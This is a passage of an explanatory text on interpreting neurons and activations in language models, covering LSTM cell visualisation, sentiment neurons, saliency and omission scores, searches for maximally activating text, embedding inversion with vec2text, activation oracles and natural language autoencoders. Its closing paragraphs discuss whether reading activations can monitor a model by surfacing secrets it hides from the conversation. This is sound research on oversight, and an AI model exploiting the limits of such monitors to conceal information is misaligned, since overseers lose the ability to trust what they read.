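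The audio results show that order in time is not a serious obstacle by itself, but these tests don't cover attention with a continuous input. Vision transformers apply attention to images, which are continuous. Fel and colleagues made optimised pictures for them, and Allakhverdov and colleagues rebuilt images from their features. Attention therefore prevents neither activation maximisation nor feature inversion, although it leaves a deconvnet without fixed filters and switches to follow. Finding the best input for a neuron in a language model is harder largely because it requires choosing whole words, each of which can change the effect of the others.

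## How are neurons in sequence models read instead?

Text is already readable, so researchers can display a neuron's activation directly on it. A program feeds a passage to the network, records the neuron's activation at each character or word, and colours the text to show those values. This requires no gradients or search, and it shows weak responses as well as strong ones. Other questions, such as which word caused a response, require other methods.

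### Colouring text by activation

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, coloured text for LSTMs that they had trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the source code of Linux, an operating system. An LSTM keeps its long-term information in cells. At each character, the value c of a cell changes by the rule

c(t) = f × c(t − 1) + i × g

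where f is the forget gate, i is the input gate and g is the new content. The colours ran from red for −1 to blue for +1, after a function had squeezed the cell's value into that range.

Some cells were easy to interpret. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line began. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one grew stronger the further a block of code was indented.

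The update rule allows a cell to measure the length of a line. Suppose that a line break sets the cell to 1, and that at every other character the forget gate is 0.98 and the input gate is 0. The value falls to 0.49 after 35 characters and 0.24 after 70. Lines in their copy of *War and Peace* are about 70 characters long, so a low value indicates that the line is about to end.

A cell that tracks quotations needs a forget gate much closer to 1. After 230 characters, a cell would keep about 1% of its value with the gate at 0.98 and about 79% with it at 0.999. Karpathy and colleagues found cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, even though training had carried gradients back over only 100. They suggest that such cells develop on short quotations and then also work on longer ones.

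Karpathy and colleagues compared an LSTM with a model that uses only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks and closing brackets, which depend on text further back. So it does retain information about that earlier text, but the comparison does not establish that it relies on the displayed cells, because the researchers did not alter them.

Cells like these are a small minority. Karpathy put the share that had learned something interpretable at about 5%.

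### A single neuron for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a neuron by starting from a concept instead of looking through coloured text. They trained a kind of LSTM with 4,096 cells to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They did not use labels for positive and negative reviews in this training.

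They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the cells' values at the end of each review. The classifier relied on one cell in particular, whose values formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold on this cell alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 cells.

This approach only finds neurons for concepts that someone thinks to test. High accuracy also doesn't rule out the cell responding to other things. Radford and colleagues went further by fixing the cell's value while the network was writing. The network produced positive reviews when the value was 1 and negative ones when it was −1, though some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. The cell therefore affects what the network writes, which coloured text alone could not have shown.

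### Scoring words by gradient or by removal

A coloured passage shows where a neuron is active but not which earlier words made it active. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) adapted the saliency map to this problem. They trained three recurrent networks to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and computed the gradient of the category score with respect to each of the 60 numbers in each word's embedding. They displayed the sizes of the gradients as a grid with one row per word.

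For "I hate the movie", all three networks had their largest gradients in the row for "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's gradients were misleading. They were large only in the second clause, which suggested that "hate" had little effect. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative and classified the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have determined the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that gradients are too rough an approximation for such cases. One possible reason is the problem that Shrikumar and colleagues described for images, where an input has a decisive effect but changing it slightly has almost none.

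Removing a word is a more direct test. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, ran a network on a sentence with and without each word and compared the final states h:

omission score = 1 − cosine(h with the word, h without it)

Suppose the state is (3, 4) for a whole sentence, (4, 3) without "the" and (4, −3) without "pizza". The cosines with the whole-sentence state are 0.96 and 0, so the scores are 0.04 for "the" and 1 for "pizza".

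They used two networks that read image captions, one to predict the features of the image and the other to predict the next word. In the image network, nouns had the highest scores. When they removed "pizza" from one caption, the photograph that best matched the network's prediction changed from a pizza on a plate to a table with salad-like dishes. In the next-word network, the scores were more even, and function words such as prepositions mattered relatively more.

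The identity of the removed word explained 48% of the variation in scores for the image network and 38% for the language model. The word's grammatical role and position explained some of the rest. For example, nouns such as "zebra" had high scores as the subject of a sentence but low scores after "and". Removing a word can also leave a sentence ungrammatical, so part of a score may reflect the broken grammar, much as a grey square can itself affect an image classifier.

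Omission scores describe the whole state, so to study single neurons, Kádár and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation at every word of a large set of captions and listed the phrases that ended where the activation was highest. One neuron in the language model responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of movement, as in "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing".

Colouring whole captions showed how some neurons carried information forward. One neuron in the image network responded to food that accompanied other food. In one caption it was moderately active at "broccoli", less active at "on a", more active at "plate" and most active at "potatoes". A list of short phrases would have included "potatoes" but not the earlier "broccoli" that contributed to the response.

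### Searching for the text that excites a neuron most

Existing text contains only some of the possible inputs. As the previous section explained, a search that moves freely among embeddings usually ends at a point that belongs to no word. Poerner and colleagues instead searched among mixtures of real words, using networks of the same design as Kádár and colleagues'. At each position, the input is

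p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

where each e is a word's embedding and the shares p add up to 1. Gradient steps can change the shares gradually. To end with one word, the program raises each share to the power 1/τ, rescales the results to add up to 1, and slowly lowers the temperature τ:

```
               word A    word B    word C

τ = 1            0.50      0.30      0.20
τ = 0.5          0.66      0.24      0.11
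τ = 0.1          0.99      0.01      0.00
```

Random noise at every step lets other words take the lead for a while. The technique is called the Gumbel-softmax trick.

For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best five-word phrase in the captions was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which had a higher activation of 13.32. This phrase is not natural English, but it suggests that the neuron responds to motorbikes as well as horses, which the best caption phrase did not show. For the neuron that predicts "umbrella", the search kept the words "under an" at the end, so the language model had probably learned something about grammar. The phrases for the image network rarely contained such function words.

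Bäuerle and Wexler found one reason the same technique was unpredictable on BERT. In one run, "hands" would have activated the neuron most at one position in a sentence. But its share of the mixture fell early, and as the temperature dropped, the search could not return to it. The search ended with a choice of three word pieces, none of which activated the neuron much. The gradient measures how much a word helps activate the neuron as part of the current mixture, but the word may activate it much more on its own.

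Thompson and colleagues avoided mixtures altogether. Their method always keeps real tokens and uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. It also favours fluent text by maximising

activation − λ × surprise

where surprise is the average cross-entropy of the tokens, which is high when a language model finds them improbable. The best value of λ differs from neuron to neuron, so the method uses eight values at once:

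1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, one for each λ.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
4. Run all the variants through the model and keep the best one for each λ.
5. Repeat from step 2, 300 times in all.

Every 30 rounds, the program keeps only one text and restarts from it, because the search often gets stuck.

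They tried this on Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. One neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases that introduce examples. Two of the texts they found show what λ does:

```
                                      activation   surprise   λ = 0.5   λ = 1

fluent, ends "so for example"              7.34       3.48      5.60     3.86
garbled, ends "example,"                  10.16       8.16      6.08     2.00
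```

The garbled text scores higher than the fluent one when λ is 0.5, but lower when λ is 1. For comparison, ordinary passages of this length have an average surprise of 3.7.

The neuron also responded to "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations like "ie example, if" activated it strongly, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. Thompson and colleagues compared these texts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most in a collection of 500 million tokens. At a surprise of about 4, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those passages did.

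The search did not reliably find the highest activation. In 60 runs from different starting texts, the best activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated texts also produced activations of up to 5 in this neuron, so the example phrases describe only its strong responses. The researchers couldn't work out what a neuron in layer 3 did. The best texts the search found for it contained list numbers, words for components and the word "depending".

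In another test, they searched for texts that matched random directions in the model's activations. When they allowed only reasonably fluent results, scanning 100 million tokens of existing text did slightly better than the search. Searching is therefore mainly useful for finding unusual inputs, such as misspellings, that existing text rarely contains.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

A neuron's strongest examples depend on the collection they come from. BERT's last layer computes 768 numbers for a whole sentence, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treated each number as a neuron. For neuron 221, the strongest examples among questions from the website Quora asked about the meanings of songs. The strongest examples from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking an object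 out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Using only the Quora questions would have given a convincing but wrong explanation of this neuron. To see how common such cases are, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences from four collections. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most excited a neuron, 82% of the sets that most excited a random direction, and 14% of the sets chosen at random. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

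The geometry of BERT's states offers an explanation. Sentences on similar subjects have similar states, and each collection occupies its own region. Here is an example with two numbers per sentence, in which the neuron is the first number:

```
                              state      neuron

questions about songs        (4, 9)        4
questions about maths        (2, 8)        2

sentences about dates        (4, 1)        4
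sentences about places       (2, 2)        2
```

The neuron activates most strongly for songs among the questions and for dates among the other sentences. Each group has a clear theme because its members lie close together, not because the neuron detects it. A random direction would also pick out some cluster in each collection, which explains why random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons.

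This resembles what Szegedy and colleagues found in image classifiers. Some neurons in language models may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word are more likely to behave consistently. Each of its sets of top examples came from at least two collections, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

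### Explanations that a language model writes and scores

Nobody can inspect coloured text for every neuron in a large model, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2. According to The Decoder, a news site, GPT-4 writes a short explanation from passages and the neuron's activations on them. To score the explanation, GPT-4 then uses it to predict the activations on a text. This scoring is much like Chiaburu and colleagues' later test of image features.

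The score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose that a neuron responds to the names of months. On a sentence of seven words, two explanations would do as follows:

```
                     They  march  in  March  and  in  May     score

real activations       0     0     0    10     0   0   10
"names of months"      0     0     0    10     0   0   10      1.0
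"the word march"       0    10     0    10     0   0    0      0.3
```

The second explanation gets one word right, wrongly includes the verb and misses "May".

OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted. Scores rose when larger models wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's.

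A low score can mean that the explanation is bad or that the neuron has no short explanation, for example because it is polysemantic. An explanation that scores high on one collection of text may fail on another.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied two stricter tests to the explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The first was whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation, and on no others. The second was whether changing the neuron causes a change in how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations given the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The sentiment neuron had passed a test of the second kind, but it was a single neuron that Radford and colleagues had chosen for its close link to sentiment.

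### Recovering the text itself

Instead of describing neurons, a program can try to rebuild the text from a network's numbers, as feature inversion does for images. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, did this for text embeddings, which represent a whole passage by a single list of numbers so that programs can compare passages by meaning. Their system, vec2text, uses two trained models:

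1. The inverter writes a first guess at the passage from its embedding.
2. The program computes the embedding of the guess.
3. The corrector receives the guess, its embedding and the target embedding, and writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which tried to reproduce the results, explains that the corrector also receives the difference between the two embeddings. This difference shows the direction in which the guess is wrong.

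On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, one correction step recovered none of the texts exactly, even though the embeddings of the guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the targets. After 20 steps, the similarity was 0.99 and 40.2% of the texts were exactly right. Texts with very similar embeddings can therefore still differ in wording, just as images with closely matching codes can still look different. In the best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). Longer texts are harder to recover: with embeddings from an OpenAI model, one correction step exactly recovered 5.2% of passages averaging 32 tokens and 1.4% of those averaging 81.

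SipIt, the left-to-right recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues described in the previous section, needs the model's weights but no trained inverter. It tries each token at most once at each position, so recovering a text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ for testing every possible text of that length.

SipIt is also guaranteed to recover the correct token from a noisy stored state if the noise is less than half the margin. The margin is the smallest distance between the states that two different next tokens would produce after the same preceding text. For example, if the margin is 1 and noise has moved the stored state by 0.4, the correct token's state is 0.4 away, while every other token's state is at least 0.6 away.

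Neither method explains what any one neuron detects, because both use information spread over the whole list. Rotating a layer's activations, as in the earlier example with lamps and beds, changes what every number responds to, but anyone who knows the rotation can reverse it and recover the text just as well. Recovering the text therefore doesn't support one account of the individual neurons over another.

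Recovery doesn't depend on learning, either, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem holds even for a transformer with random weights. Similarly, guided backpropagation could produce a detailed image of a cat from an untrained network. Recovering the exact prompt shows that the information is present, but not which parts of it the model will use or how.

### Training a model to describe activations

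The newest methods train a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Most describe the full list of activations at one or more tokens, not a single neuron.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations. A person writes a question containing placeholder tokens, and the program inserts recorded activations at those positions. The training questions have known answers, such as which tokens came before or after the one the activations came from, or what instructions the model that produced the activations had received. A person can also insert the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature to ask about one feature at a time.

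The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). The paper distinguishes information present in an activation from information the oracle can express. An oracle can have a blind spot for a particular concept, so an output that omits the concept is only weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

Training also requires correct answers, but researchers often don't know what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their method, from the AI company Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify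 Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this method uses ordinary English, whereas a sparse autoencoder writes an activation as a sum of learned directions.

At first the verbaliser produced nonsense, because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers began by training both copies on activations paired with another language model's summaries of the preceding text. The rest of the training rewarded accurate reconstruction, with a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation and learned to favour those that allowed a better reconstruction.

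The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean activation has an error of 1 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends the method to differences between activations.

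To test whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that token.

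When the addition was strong enough, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The result is still good evidence that the description had captured a plan for the rhyme, since the model had not yet written the second line.

The descriptions also contain false statements. A description of a passage about a dynasty, for example, might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at neighbouring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that false claims about the text do not become rarer with training. The reconstructions do improve, so the fraction of variance explained doesn't measure how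 truthful the descriptions are.

A description could also score well on reconstruction by simply retelling the preceding text, without indicating what the model does with it. This is possible because the text determines the activation and the reconstructor is a copy of the model. The rhyme is a more convincing case than a good summary because the planned word was not in the prompt.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In its analysis, reading activations can reveal more than reading the conversation only when the activations contain something the conversation does not, such as a secret the model learned in fine-tuning. Even then, the verbaliser's words may not come from the activation. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the same model, so it may use their shared prior knowledge to fill in what the model would typically say. The paper's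 experiments do not separate this prior knowledge from information in the activation.
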